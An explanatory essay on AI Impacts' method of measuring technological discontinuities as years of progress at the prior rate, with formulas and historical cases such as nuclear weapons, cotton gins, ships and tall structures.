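# Measuring technological jumps in years of progress at the prior rate

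## What the measure is and why it was devised

Technologies mostly improve in small steps, and occasionally in a large one. One way to measure a large step is to calculate how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, applied this measure to 38 historical trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains the measure with invented numbers. In its example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since five years passed between the two records, the development came 95 years early, and AI Impacts would call it a 95-year discontinuity.

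The "units" are those of the metric, the quantity a researcher has chosen to follow, such as the top speed of aircraft in miles per hour or the length of the longest bridge span in feet. The researcher then compiles a record series, a dated list of the best values achieved so far. A new bridge enters the list only if its span is longer than every earlier one, so the series never falls and stays flat between records. The jump is the rise from the previous record to the new one.

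A trend is the line or curve that the researcher uses to describe how the records grew over time. On a linear trend the metric gains the same amount every year, as with the 2 units above. On an exponential trend it gains the same percentage every year, so it doubles in a fixed time and the yearly gain keeps growing. For book production in western Europe before the printing press, AI Impacts calculated a doubling time of 104 years. A single doubling time can fit both the seventh century and the fifteenth, which no fixed number of extra books per year could do. The prior trend is the trend up to the jump, and the prior rate is its yearly progress.

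The measure requires a prior trend to compare a jump with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one after no earlier progress, so the jump equals infinitely many years of progress at the prior rate. AI Impacts excludes such jumps because every metric that starts at zero has one.

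### Why years

A gain in feet can't be compared directly with a gain in knots, but both can be expressed as years of progress at the prior rate. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts it 132 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of delivering a 140-character message. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power per kilogram.

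Expressing the new record as a multiple of the old one would also remove units such as feet and knots, but a ratio leaves out the metric's normal rate of progress. A doubling is routine for a metric that doubles every two years and extraordinary for one that doubles every five centuries. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, an early public account of the idea, compared explosives by the number of tree stumps they could destroy. A weight of explosive that could destroy one stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Power per weight had doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, and it then doubled more than eleven times at once. At the old pace, eleven doublings would take something like 6,000 years, her estimate before the later figure of 7,000.

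The number of years also shows how far off a forecast would have been. In the 600-unit example, someone who had extended the old trend would have expected 800 units 95 years from now.

The drawback is that the figure depends as much on how slow progress was beforehand as on the new achievement. AI Impacts' table for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic lists Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, as a jump of 1,465 years, and the first intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots, as a jump of about 500. The missile was a far greater gain in speed, but it arrived when ships and then aircraft had been raising the record quickly for decades, so each extra knot represented far fewer years of progress.

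### Where the measure came from

AI Impacts grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. According to Discover magazine, its founders were researchers at two institutions in Berkeley, the University of California and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some observers expected AI to improve abruptly, and Grace argued for asking early whether it would, because the answer determines which other evidence is useful. If AI reaches human level through the continuation of existing processes, one can learn a good deal from how fast machines are replacing workers or how fast AI performance is rising. If it gets there in a leap, these indicators are much less useful. According to the project page, a large jump would also arguably make the arrival of advanced AI more surprising, more dangerous and more likely to shift power.

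If big jumps turned out to be rare among past technologies in many fields, researchers could start by expecting them to be rare in AI, then revise that expectation using evidence specific to AI.

The nuclear weapons study, which AI Impacts dates to 31 December 2014, preceded the project page by about a month. In August 2015 AI Impacts (2015) offered rewards of $50 to $500 for further examples. The group then knew of two good ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and was already measuring them by the "number of years worth of progress at past rates". It preferred cases that represented more than 20 times a normal year's progress, happened within a year, and showed up on a broad metric rather than a contrived one. Over time it gathered around ninety suggestions through the rewards, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs that looked abrupt.

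Several people worked on the cases between 2015 and 2019, not all using the same methods. In 2019 the group tried to make the studies consistent, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of that December. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, published in April 2020, Grace reported ten events, from the Pyramid of Djoser to a 1987 ceramic superconductor, that she judged to be clear jumps of more than a century of progress at the prior rate on at least one metric. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere independently applied the same measure to ship size and the time needed to sail around the world.

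The list of ten events is more certain than what it implies about AI. The group looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. On its AGI page, which dates from before the collection was complete, the group wrote of an "extremely low base rate" and found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing. By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had supposed, though still not that common. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but had come to think that the search had not been very effective.

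### A jump in level and a change of rate

In the 600-unit example, the metric rises to 800 in one step. If it then goes back to gaining 2 units a year, the level has jumped but the rate of progress is unchanged. Now suppose instead that there is no such step, and that from 600 onwards a new record arrives every year, each 12 units above the last. The first record represents six years of progress in one year, so it is only five years ahead, and no later record is a larger jump. The metric still passes 800 within seventeen years, but someone looking only for large single jumps would find none.

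Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the rate of progress in land speed records went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. AI Impacts still found no jump of more than ten years when it measured each record against linear progress across the whole series. Grace explains that the records followed one another so closely that none was far from the average up to that point. The same reasoning applies to the possibility that AI systems might speed up AI research in a feedback loop. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might look much like one from the outside.

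Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often come together. In 1987 the compound YBa2Cu3O7 raised the highest known temperature of superconduction (the loss of all electrical resistance) from around 30 kelvin to over 90. AI Impacts counts that as a jump of 140 years, and the rate of progress also changed at that point, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace noticed a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the link is real, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come. She calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, and there are counterexamples. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and her impression is that no one built a larger one for some forty years.

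### The size of a jump and its effect on the world

The *Great Eastern* was also a large jump with little practical benefit. It was around 400 years ahead of the trend for Royal Navy warships, which AI Impacts used because it had no full series for ships in general. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years until a new owner used it to lay telegraph cable. The 1858 telegraph, a jump of 2,085 years, failed after six weeks, and Queen Victoria's message took more than sixteen hours to get through. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

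Penicillin is the opposite case. A later AI Impacts post lists it with flight and the transistor among major technologies, chosen for the important new capabilities they brought. But the group found no ten-year jump in American syphilis cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. From a tentative reading of the medical literature, Grace suspects that the drug was not much more effective than its predecessor for patients who completed the treatment. It was far less terrible to take, but nobody had kept figures over time on how unpleasant the treatments were.

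Nuclear weapons were important, but the 7,000-year figure applies to only one metric. AI Impacts also tried to compare costs. In 2014 dollars, the bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, counting only the expense of making one more, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough and somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional weapon, but it gives no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar.

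There may be a general reason for this. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so muzzle speed would jump while value for money hardly moved. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* also suggests that people search hardest for improvements on the metrics they care about most, and so find many small ones. AI Impacts does not claim to know how well the evidence supports the argument about guns. Nuclear weapons seem to fit it, but a single case with weak cost data is only weak support.

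### What the measurer has to decide

Expressing a jump in years involves several decisions. The measurer has to choose a metric and gather its records. For cotton ginning (removing the seeds from raw cotton), AI Impacts lists eight candidate metrics, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injuries. Given a prior rate, the measurer can then calculate the jump in years.

The prior rate depends on the shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was a jump of 400 years if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but of 11 or 13 years if they had been following a hyperbolic trend, which speeds up toward infinity at a finite date. The prior rate also depends on the start date, the date of the earliest record used. The land speed series shows no jump of ten years or more when treated as a whole, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years when split into several linear trends.

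After calculating a jump in years, the measurer still has to judge whether it is large and whether it stands out from the ordinary scatter of the records. AI Impacts uses thresholds of ten and a hundred years to judge size. In the series for book production, the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart, and Grace did not find it very surprising that some were a century ahead of the best-guess curve.

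## Choosing a metric and assembling the record

People usually suggest a case by naming an invention, but an invention has no single trend. AI Impacts imagines someone reporting that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The obvious metric is hook strength over time, but stronger hooks might also change annual spending on hooks or how many fish one hook can catch. The researchers would look for records of all three. The metrics they followed depended largely on what data they could find, and they dropped many suggestions when they found no data.

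### One invention, many metrics

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 used wire teeth, turning through a metal grate, to pull cotton fiber off its seeds. AI Impacts lists these metrics on which a new gin might bring progress:

- how much cotton a gin can clean in a minute in an ideal laboratory test
- how much its users clean with it in a day
- the same daily output, divided by the number of workers
- output per worker, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
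- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries to workers
- the prevalence of gins
- the value of cotton

To specify a metric fully, a researcher has to say how they get the data. AI Impacts gives a candid example: cotton ginned per day by users, according to a source that its staff could find in a day of searching online.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures gins by pounds of cotton per person per day. The group cared most about something like the cost of a dollar's worth of cotton, because that is what people were trying to improve, but pounds per person per day is simpler and old sources often report it. This metric leaves out the price of the machine. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 scores well because it ran on animals, wind or water and needed few workers, but it was expensive and needed a reinforced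 building. The metric also ignores injuries, the skill needed to run a gin and the quality of the fiber. Whitney's gin damaged the fiber, but it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow and which earlier gins processed poorly.

AI Impacts calculates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the prior trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Cost matters more, but AI Impacts had no cost series and could only look for indirect signs. Most plantations had one of the new gins within about five years, but an older type, the foot gin, stayed in use for at least sixty years more. American cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path. From these signs, AI Impacts tentatively doubts that the gin was a jump of a century or more in cost.

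AI Impacts also ruled out metrics that were almost certain to contain uninteresting jumps. Some are artificial, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to Grace's street over the period when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. Others matter to almost no one, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The group also left out near copies of metrics already known to contain a jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb probably jumps too, and it adds no information.

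### When the definition decides the result

Even for a metric as simple as height, the definition can change the size of a jump by a factor of nearly two hundred. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower, 300 meters tall in 1889, is a jump of about 10,000 years among the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years among the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time.

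The gain is the same in both cases, about 131 meters over the Washington Monument of 1884, but the prior rate differs. The tallest Egyptian pyramid reached 146.5 meters, and Grace notes that people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Nothing was more than a fifth taller than the pyramid until the Eiffel Tower. Spread over 10,000 years, 131 meters is about 1.3 centimeters a year.

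The height of the tallest structure still standing can fall, but an all-time record cannot. When a storm or fire destroyed a spire and nobody replaced it, the title passed to something shorter. St Nikolai held it in 1874 at 147.3 meters, Rouen Cathedral in 1876 at 151, and the Washington Monument by 1884 at 169.3. Neither church set an all-time record, but the recovery in height makes the trend before the Eiffel Tower much faster, and at that rate the tower's 131-meter gain would have taken about sixty years. The churches also count as jumps in this series, of 224 and 307 years, while the Washington Monument no longer stands out.

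AI Impacts compiled four series. It separated freestanding structures from those that rely on guy wires, such as television masts, and put buildings, which people regularly occupy, in their own category. The size of a jump in years therefore depends on the series.

| Series | Washington Monument, 1884 | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Burj Khalifa, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest ever, all structures on land | 106 | about 10,000 | under 10 |
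| Tallest ever, freestanding | 106 | about 10,000 | 32 |
| Tallest still standing, freestanding | under 10 | 54 | 35 |
| Tallest ever, buildings only | not a building | not a building | 90 |

The Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai is an ordinary advance in the first row because guyed masts had held the overall height record since 1954, and one was already over 600 meters tall. The tallest building before it was only about 510 meters.

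None of these definitions is mistaken. The all-time series tracks what builders have shown to be possible, and the series of surviving structures tracks the structures still standing to be surpassed. But they differ in how well they support extrapolation, and the smaller figure for the Eiffel Tower is better for that purpose. Grace judged the 54-year jump a clear departure from its trend but did not say the same of the 10,000-year jump, whose prior trend is too unclear for the jump's size to mean much.

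### Metrics with a hidden entry condition

Some metrics include a technology only after it passes a threshold on a different quantity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks the speed of vehicles that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic. Passenger ships and airliners count even if they never carried one, but a faster vehicle without the range to cross the ocean does not.

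In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified First World War bomber. The flight took about sixteen hours at an average of 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the prior trend. Airplanes had existed since 1903, but the early ones could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was some 1,600 miles. The record of Atlantic crossing speeds therefore shows sixteen years of gains in airplane speed as a single jump.

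Grace tested this explanation by asking what would have happened without the range condition. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Six years overstates the lead because it compares an airplane's momentary top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. She thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead on equal terms, so airplanes would have overtaken ships gradually. AI Impacts' airspeed series, which has no range condition, supports her view, since it contains no jump of more than ten years before 1956.

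The figure of 351 years still correctly measures how suddenly the Atlantic crossing became faster, and a general or a mail company would have experienced that change. But it is a poor guide to how suddenly airplanes improved.

The transatlantic record counted only completed crossings, which also set a minimum size for the jump made by the intercontinental missile of 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches before its engines shut off. By Grace's rough calculation, which ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross was therefore hundreds of years ahead of aircraft at the prior rate of progress. Someone who watched rockets gaining speed faster than airplanes could have predicted the jump, but the transatlantic record alone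 was not enough to predict it because it included no earlier rockets.

When a new kind of machine takes a record, it is worth looking for earlier results from that kind of machine that fell below the threshold on the same metric. A metric can also have a ceiling, such as 100 percent on a test, which limits how large a jump can appear near the top.

### Rules for entering a record

Sources often give a range of values or dates for a record. AI Impacts has rules for both cases, and each rule changes the size in years of the jump at that record and at the next one.

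If a source puts the best value in 1909 somewhere between 10 and 12, AI Impacts enters 10, the highest value it is confident of. This makes the 1909 jump smaller and the next one larger. For example, if the prior rate is 0.5 units a year and the next record is 18, in 1914, the gain measured from 10 is 8 units. That is sixteen years of progress in five years, so the new record is 11 years ahead. Measured from 12, the gain is 6 units, or twelve years of progress, and the record is 7 years ahead. Only the first result passes the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts may therefore add a note when the higher value is likely and would affect the next record.

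If the sources show only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, AI Impacts dates it to 2015. A late date can make the jump up to five years too small. It can also make the next jump up to five years too large, because progress toward the next record is measured from that date. This error hardly matters for a jump as large as the first nuclear weapons, but it matters a great deal for jumps near the threshold. The Bent Pyramid in Egypt, built about 4,600 years ago, was a 12-year jump, but the sources disagree by about five years on its construction date, and AI Impacts disregarded the jump.

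A record also needs at least two earlier points before it can count as a discontinuity, because a single point doesn't give a rate. Two may still be too few. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, had a prior trend of sorts, based on estimates of how fast people could cross by drifting or in Viking ships, and it still produced a jump of 1,465 years. AI Impacts attributes the jump to causes other than technology, namely that crossing times vary, the crew had learned from the first voyage, and this time they were heading for the place they reached. With a longer history of crossings, the first voyage would not have been a record. A list of best values is informative only after enough attempts.

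The remaining rule is to exclude points where earlier records are probably missing, although these points can still help establish the trend. A missing record merges two jumps into one. At a fixed linear prior rate, their sizes in years add, so two unremarkable 7-year steps look like a single 14-year discontinuity. AI Impacts therefore searches hardest for records just before an apparent jump.

In its series for Atlantic passenger travel, the fastest crossings AI Impacts could find between Columbus and 1841 came from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. Only three of these voyages set records, and those three were far faster than the rest. They may be errors, or other types of ship may have been crossing quickly without leaving data. So AI Impacts used the voyages to estimate the long-run trend but measured no jumps in that period.

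There is a narrower doubt about the supersonic airliner Concorde, because earlier record flights may be missing from the data. Concorde was a 19-year jump in 1973, after fifteen years with no known new record. In 1979 an aircraft of a 1965 design set the record for subsonic crossings, so a flight of that speed might have taken place in 1965 and gone unnoticed. When AI Impacts added this hypothetical flight to the series, Concorde was still about twenty years ahead. An earlier supersonic crossing would change the result. The group found none but could not rule one out.

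AI Impacts judges the *Great Eastern* without a complete series for ships by asking what a missing record could change. It measured jumps among the pyramids on the same basis: the early records are surely incomplete, but the jumps are so large that a few extra mounds or towers would make little difference.

### Early cotton gins

The cotton gin data are much weaker. Most of the figures are secondhand or thirdhand claims about gins in the 1700s. AI Impacts sorted them into credible and not credible, acknowledging that it might have misclassified some. It set aside Whitney's claim that his gin could produce 1,250 pounds per person per day, because estimates for later and better versions are below 400. It dated each figure by when someone made the claim, because the dates of invention are hard to find and gins improved gradually between the named inventions. A gin can therefore appear in the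 series years after people began to use it.

In these data, the foot gin of 1747 and Eve's gin of 1788 are each a jump of more than a thousand years of progress at the prior rate. Whitney's famous machine is a much smaller jump. The first two are so large because output per person grew only about 0.05 percent a year before 1747. At that rate it takes nearly 1,400 years to double, so a gin that merely doubled the known record would be more than a thousand years ahead. A few lost reports of slightly better gins from the 1600s or early 1700s could raise the prior rate and divide the jump into small steps. AI Impacts thinks it is very likely missing a lot from this period and does not know whether the two jumps are real.

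The record for Whitney's gin has a more manageable gap, since the first credible figure is for an improved version made two years after the original. That version was a jump of 23 years. The original was earlier and somewhat less productive, so it can have been at most 25 years ahead. If the original accounted for half of the progress since Eve's gin, it was 13 years ahead, and the improved version no longer passes the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts bases its range of 10 to 25 years on this reasoning, assuming that no other gin came between Eve's and Whitney's.

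### Widely spaced samples

Regular data can also mislead if the points are far apart. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden of how many books western Europe had produced in the preceding hundred years. The estimates come once per century up to 1500 and every fifty years after that. The series contains jumps of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Gutenberg developed his press around 1439, so only the last two jumps could be related to it.

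AI Impacts warns that when data points are far apart, a jump of a hundred years might not be noticeable from one year to the next. If points are a century apart and production grows in one century by as much as the prior trend would have managed in two, the new point is 100 years ahead of the trend. If that growth was steady, each year brought two years' worth of progress, so in a yearly series each new record would be only one year ahead of where the prior rate would have led from the last record.

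The spacing can also hide a leap. Suppose yearly production had been constant for centuries, then suddenly doubled in 1450 and stayed at the new level. The total for the hundred years to 1500 would be one and a half times the total for the hundred years to 1450, because only half of the later period came after the change. The total for the hundred years to 1550 would be twice the 1450 total. The sudden doubling would look like two moderate steps, and no one could distinguish the two histories from the totals alone.

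AI Impacts would have preferred a more direct measure of technique, such as pages produced per worker per hour, but it had no data for that. Buringh and van Zanden attribute almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval book production per person to universities, monasteries and the growth of towns, so the jump in 1200 may not reflect any change in how scribes worked.

### Jumps on metrics that nobody tested

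A technology may show no jump on a sensible metric with a carefully assembled record and still have jumped on another metric. If several metrics matter, a jump on any one of them could give a company or an army a sudden advantage, so a smooth record on the chosen metric is only limited reassurance. Whitney's cotton gin may be an example, since AI Impacts allows that it could have been radically better on narrower metrics than cost. Similarly, a new AI model might follow the trend on the score that researchers track but be far ahead at writing code. If ten independent metrics matter and each has a 10 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 65 percent. Metrics of the same technology tend to move together, which would lower that figure, but it would stay above 10 percent.

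Anyone who can choose the metric after the fact can always find a jump. Grace observes that one event can cause jumps in many trends and that people can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so a raw count of jumps means little. Columbus's second voyage, for example, appears as a 1,465-year jump in three of the Atlantic series, for passengers, messages and military payloads. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of ten years or more across all its trends, and these came from 63 events. Grace considers it more informative to count events, or to divide the number of jumps by the number of trends examined.

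The reply deals with contrived metrics but doesn't answer the objection, which is about the far smaller number of metrics that matter. A researcher can address both points by naming the important metrics before looking at their records, then reporting how many of them improved smoothly.

AI Impacts' own collection suggests that jumps are more common in metrics for product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. Grace found that the 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three metrics approximated net value, with costs included, and none of them had a jump. She cautions that value is hard to measure, so the group could easily have missed jumps there, and that features may be over-represented because they are easy to measure. If the pattern holds, the objection is strongest where one feature matters by itself. Explosive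 power per kilogram was such a feature in 1945, because an airplane had to carry the bomb.

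## Calculating the size of a jump in years

A researcher can calculate the size of a jump from just three records and their dates: the first record on the prior trend, the last record before the jump, and the new record. The 600-unit example used a prior rate of 2 units a year without deriving it. If the series stood at 500 units fifty years before the last record, it gained 100 units in 50 years, which gives that rate.

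| Symbol | Meaning | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| ts | start date of the prior trend | year 0 |
| ys | value at the start date | 500 units |
| t0 | year of the last record before the jump | year 50 |
| y0 | value of the last record | 600 units |
| t1 | year of the new record | year 55 |
| y1 | value of the new record | 800 units |
| r | prior rate on a linear trend | 2 units per year |
| g | prior rate on an exponential trend | 0.365 percent per year |

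### Linear and exponential trends

On a linear trend, the prior rate is the total gain from the start date to the last record, divided by the years it took:

r = (y0 − ys) / (t0 − ts)

In the illustration that is 100 units over 50 years, or 2 units a year. The size is the jump divided by r, minus the years since the last record:

size = (y1 − y0) / r − (t1 − t0)

In the illustration this is 200 / 2 − 5, or 95 years.

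On an exponential trend the logarithm of the metric rises by the same amount every year, so the linear formula works on logarithms (ln is the natural logarithm):

g = ln(y0 / ys) / (t0 − ts)

size = ln(y1 / y0) / g − (t1 − t0)

Here ln(600/500) is 0.1823, and dividing it by 50 years gives a g of 0.00365. The jump is ln(800/600), or 0.2877, and dividing that by g gives about 79 years of progress. Subtracting five years leaves a size of about 74 years. This is smaller than the linear size because the yearly gain grows over time on an exponential trend.

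Counting in doublings gives the same answer and may be easier to picture. At this rate the metric doubles every 190 years. Going from 600 to 800 is about 0.415 of a doubling, which takes 79 years. Any logarithm base works as long as both formulas use the same one.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the prior trend in builder's old measurement, which estimates a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width. The exponential formula gives the same figure. The prior trend is that of the Royal Navy's largest ships of the line, which grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or 0.43 percent a year. At that rate, going from 3,853 tons to the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 would have taken 419 years. The *Great Eastern* came three years after the 1855 record, so it was 416 years ahead.

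### Metrics where lower is better

Some metrics improve by falling, such as journey times, costs and error rates. The formulas still work if the researcher keeps the minus signs. The prior rate and the jump are both negative, so dividing the jump by the rate gives a positive number of years.

*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* includes the time needed to travel around the world as one of its cases. In 1931 an airplane cut the record by 13 days, when the record had been falling by about one day a year. That is 13 years of progress in two years, so Nuño Sempere subtracts the two years and calculates a jump of 11 years. When he repeats the calculation with logarithms, so that halving the time always counts as the same amount of progress, the jump is 40.5 years.

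A linear trend has a weakness on metrics that can't fall below zero, such as travel time. Sempere points out that his linear model would eventually have predicted negative times. The floor also limits how large a jump can be. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth in 108 minutes, cutting the record by 31 hours. The prior rate was 6.1 hours a year, so his flight was worth about five years of progress in four years, and Sempere calls it a one-year jump. Even a flight that took no time would have saved less than two hours more, making the jump under a year and a half. With logarithms, Gagarin's flight is 27.5 years ahead of the trend.

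Tracking speed instead of time doesn't change the size of a jump on an exponential trend, because the logarithm of a speed is the logarithm of the distance minus the logarithm of the time. On a linear trend it can change the size a great deal. Suppose the record for a 1,000-mile journey falls from 100 hours to 80 over twenty years, and then to 40 hours two years later. In hours, the prior rate is one hour a year and the jump is 40 hours, so its size is 38 years after subtracting the two years that passed. In miles per hour, the record goes from 10 to 12.5 and then to 25. The prior rate is 0.125 a year and the jump is 12.5, so its size is 98 years. The exponential formula gives about 60 years for both.

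### Why the elapsed years come off

AI Impacts explains the subtraction with the example of a metric that makes no progress for a hundred years, then makes all the progress expected for that period at once. The group does not count this as a discontinuity. In the illustration, the record would stay at 600 for a century and then reach 800. The jump represents 100 years of linear progress, and subtracting the 100 years that passed gives a size of zero. Extending the old line from the last record would have predicted 800 for that year.

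Without the subtraction, any metric with widely spaced records would appear full of jumps. If a series followed its trend perfectly but had a new record only every twenty years, every record would represent twenty years of progress and pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although none would be a surprise.

The size is negative when a record comes late. On the exponential trend, the same stall ends 21 years late, because a century of growth at 0.365 percent a year would have raised the metric from 600 to 864.

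Subtracting the years since the last record corrects for a stall only if nobody sets a record during it. Suppose someone raises the record from 600 to 601 in year 145, five years before the stall ends. The average rate since year 0 drops from 2 units a year to about 0.7. When the metric reaches 800 in year 150, the jump of 199 units represents 286 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years since the last record gives a size of 281 years, whereas the size would have been zero without the record of 601.

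This happens because the prior rate covers only the period up to the last record. Until someone sets a new record, idle years reduce the size of the jump through the subtraction but don't affect the rate. The record of 601 adds 95 idle years to the period used for the rate and leaves only five to subtract. The lower rate has some justification, since a century with hardly any progress is a reason to expect little. But the two histories differ by a single unit, so a researcher who finds a tiny record shortly before a large jump should calculate the size both with and without it.

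### Years of progress or years early

On its project page, AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. But the same list of definitions calls a discontinuity moderate if it involves 10 to 100 "years of progress at previous rates" on one occasion, and large if it involves at least 100. The number of years early is what remains after the subtraction in the formula, whose first term is years of progress.

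A jump's size in years of progress exceeds the number of years it came early by t1 − t0, the time since the last record. The jump in the illustration would be a large discontinuity if measured by its 100 years of progress, but a moderate one if measured by the 95 years it came early. AI Impacts describes subtracting the time since the last record in its calculation, so its published sizes should be years early.

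The difference between the two definitions is negligible for nuclear weapons, which were a jump of about 7,000 years, and matters most for modest jumps after a long gap. A record that represents 30 years of progress but comes 25 years after the previous record is only 5 years early. It is a moderate discontinuity by the first definition and not a discontinuity by the second.

### The prior rate from two points or from a fitted line

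The formulas calculate the prior rate from only the first and last records on the prior trend. AI Impacts chose this method over fitting a line to all the records. It reasons that the researcher has already selected a stretch of the series with a consistent trend, so the average rate over that stretch is a reasonable estimate of expected yearly progress.

This method makes the result sensitive to errors in two records. If the first value in the illustration had been 510 instead of 500, the prior rate would have been 1.8 units a year and the size of the jump 106 years. A 2 percent error in that fifty-year-old figure would have changed the jump from moderate to large.

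Each jump also raises the prior rate for the next one. Once the series includes the record of 800, the average rate since year 0 is about 5.5 units a year. If the record reaches 900 five years later, that jump equals 13 years of progress. At the old rate of 2 units a year, it would have been 45 years.

The usual alternative is a least-squares line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data points. It uses every record, so an error in one generally matters less. But it weights every record equally, so a decade with eight small records influences the line more than a decade with one.

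Fitting a line also raises the question of where to measure the jump from. AI Impacts measures from the last record. One could instead measure how far the new record lies above the line's value for that year. An invented series shows how much the two answers can differ. Its records are 100 in year 0, 102 in year 10, 104 in year 20, 106 in year 30 and 118 in year 40, followed by a new record of 124 in year 45.

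The first and last of the five earlier records give a prior rate of 18 units in 40 years, or 0.45 units a year. The least-squares line through all five rises by 0.4 units a year and reaches 114 in year 40 and 116 in year 45.

| Prior rate | Measured from | Calculation | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last records, 0.45 | last record | (124 − 118) / 0.45 − 5 | 8.3 |
| Least-squares line, 0.40 | last record | (124 − 118) / 0.40 − 5 | 10 |
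| Least-squares line, 0.40 | fitted line | (124 − 116) / 0.40 | 20 |

The last calculation needs no subtraction, because the line's value for year 45 already includes the progress expected since year 40. The choice of starting point accounts for ten years of the difference, because the record of 118 was already 4 units, or ten years of progress, above the line. The choice of rate accounts for less than two years. A jump measured from the line includes the last record's lead as well as the new record's own gain. When the last record lies below the line, a jump measured from that record includes the progress needed to catch up to the line.

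### Which starting point to use

The right starting point depends on whether a lead over the trend lasts. If the record of 118 was a real advance that later builders could build on, the next record should be measured from 118. If it was a fluke, the trend line is a better guide to what to expect.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two statistical models that correspond to these two cases. In the regression model, each observation is the trend line plus a temporary error that does not affect the next year's value. In the random walk with drift, each year's value is the previous year's value plus a constant (the drift) and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts naturally start from the latest value.

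The random walk method is the same as AI Impacts' exponential formula. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values affect the average. The forecast adds the drift to the latest value for each year ahead. AI Impacts calculates how many years the forecast would have taken to reach the new record, then subtracts the years that actually elapsed.

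Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many chemicals. They used the data up to a past year to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They estimated the drift from only the five most recent yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. They report that the random walk is more accurate on average than regression on a time trend, especially over short periods. They also found that changes in neighboring years tend to resemble each other, which the simple random walk leaves out. They kept the two-point estimate of the drift anyway, because it was simpler and more robust.

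This is decent support for AI Impacts' choice, but it comes from a different kind of data. Yearly costs can rise or fall, so a freak value usually disappears from the series the next year, whereas a record series keeps it until someone beats it. The evidence also stops at twenty years, while measuring a jump of 95 or 400 years requires extending the trend much further.

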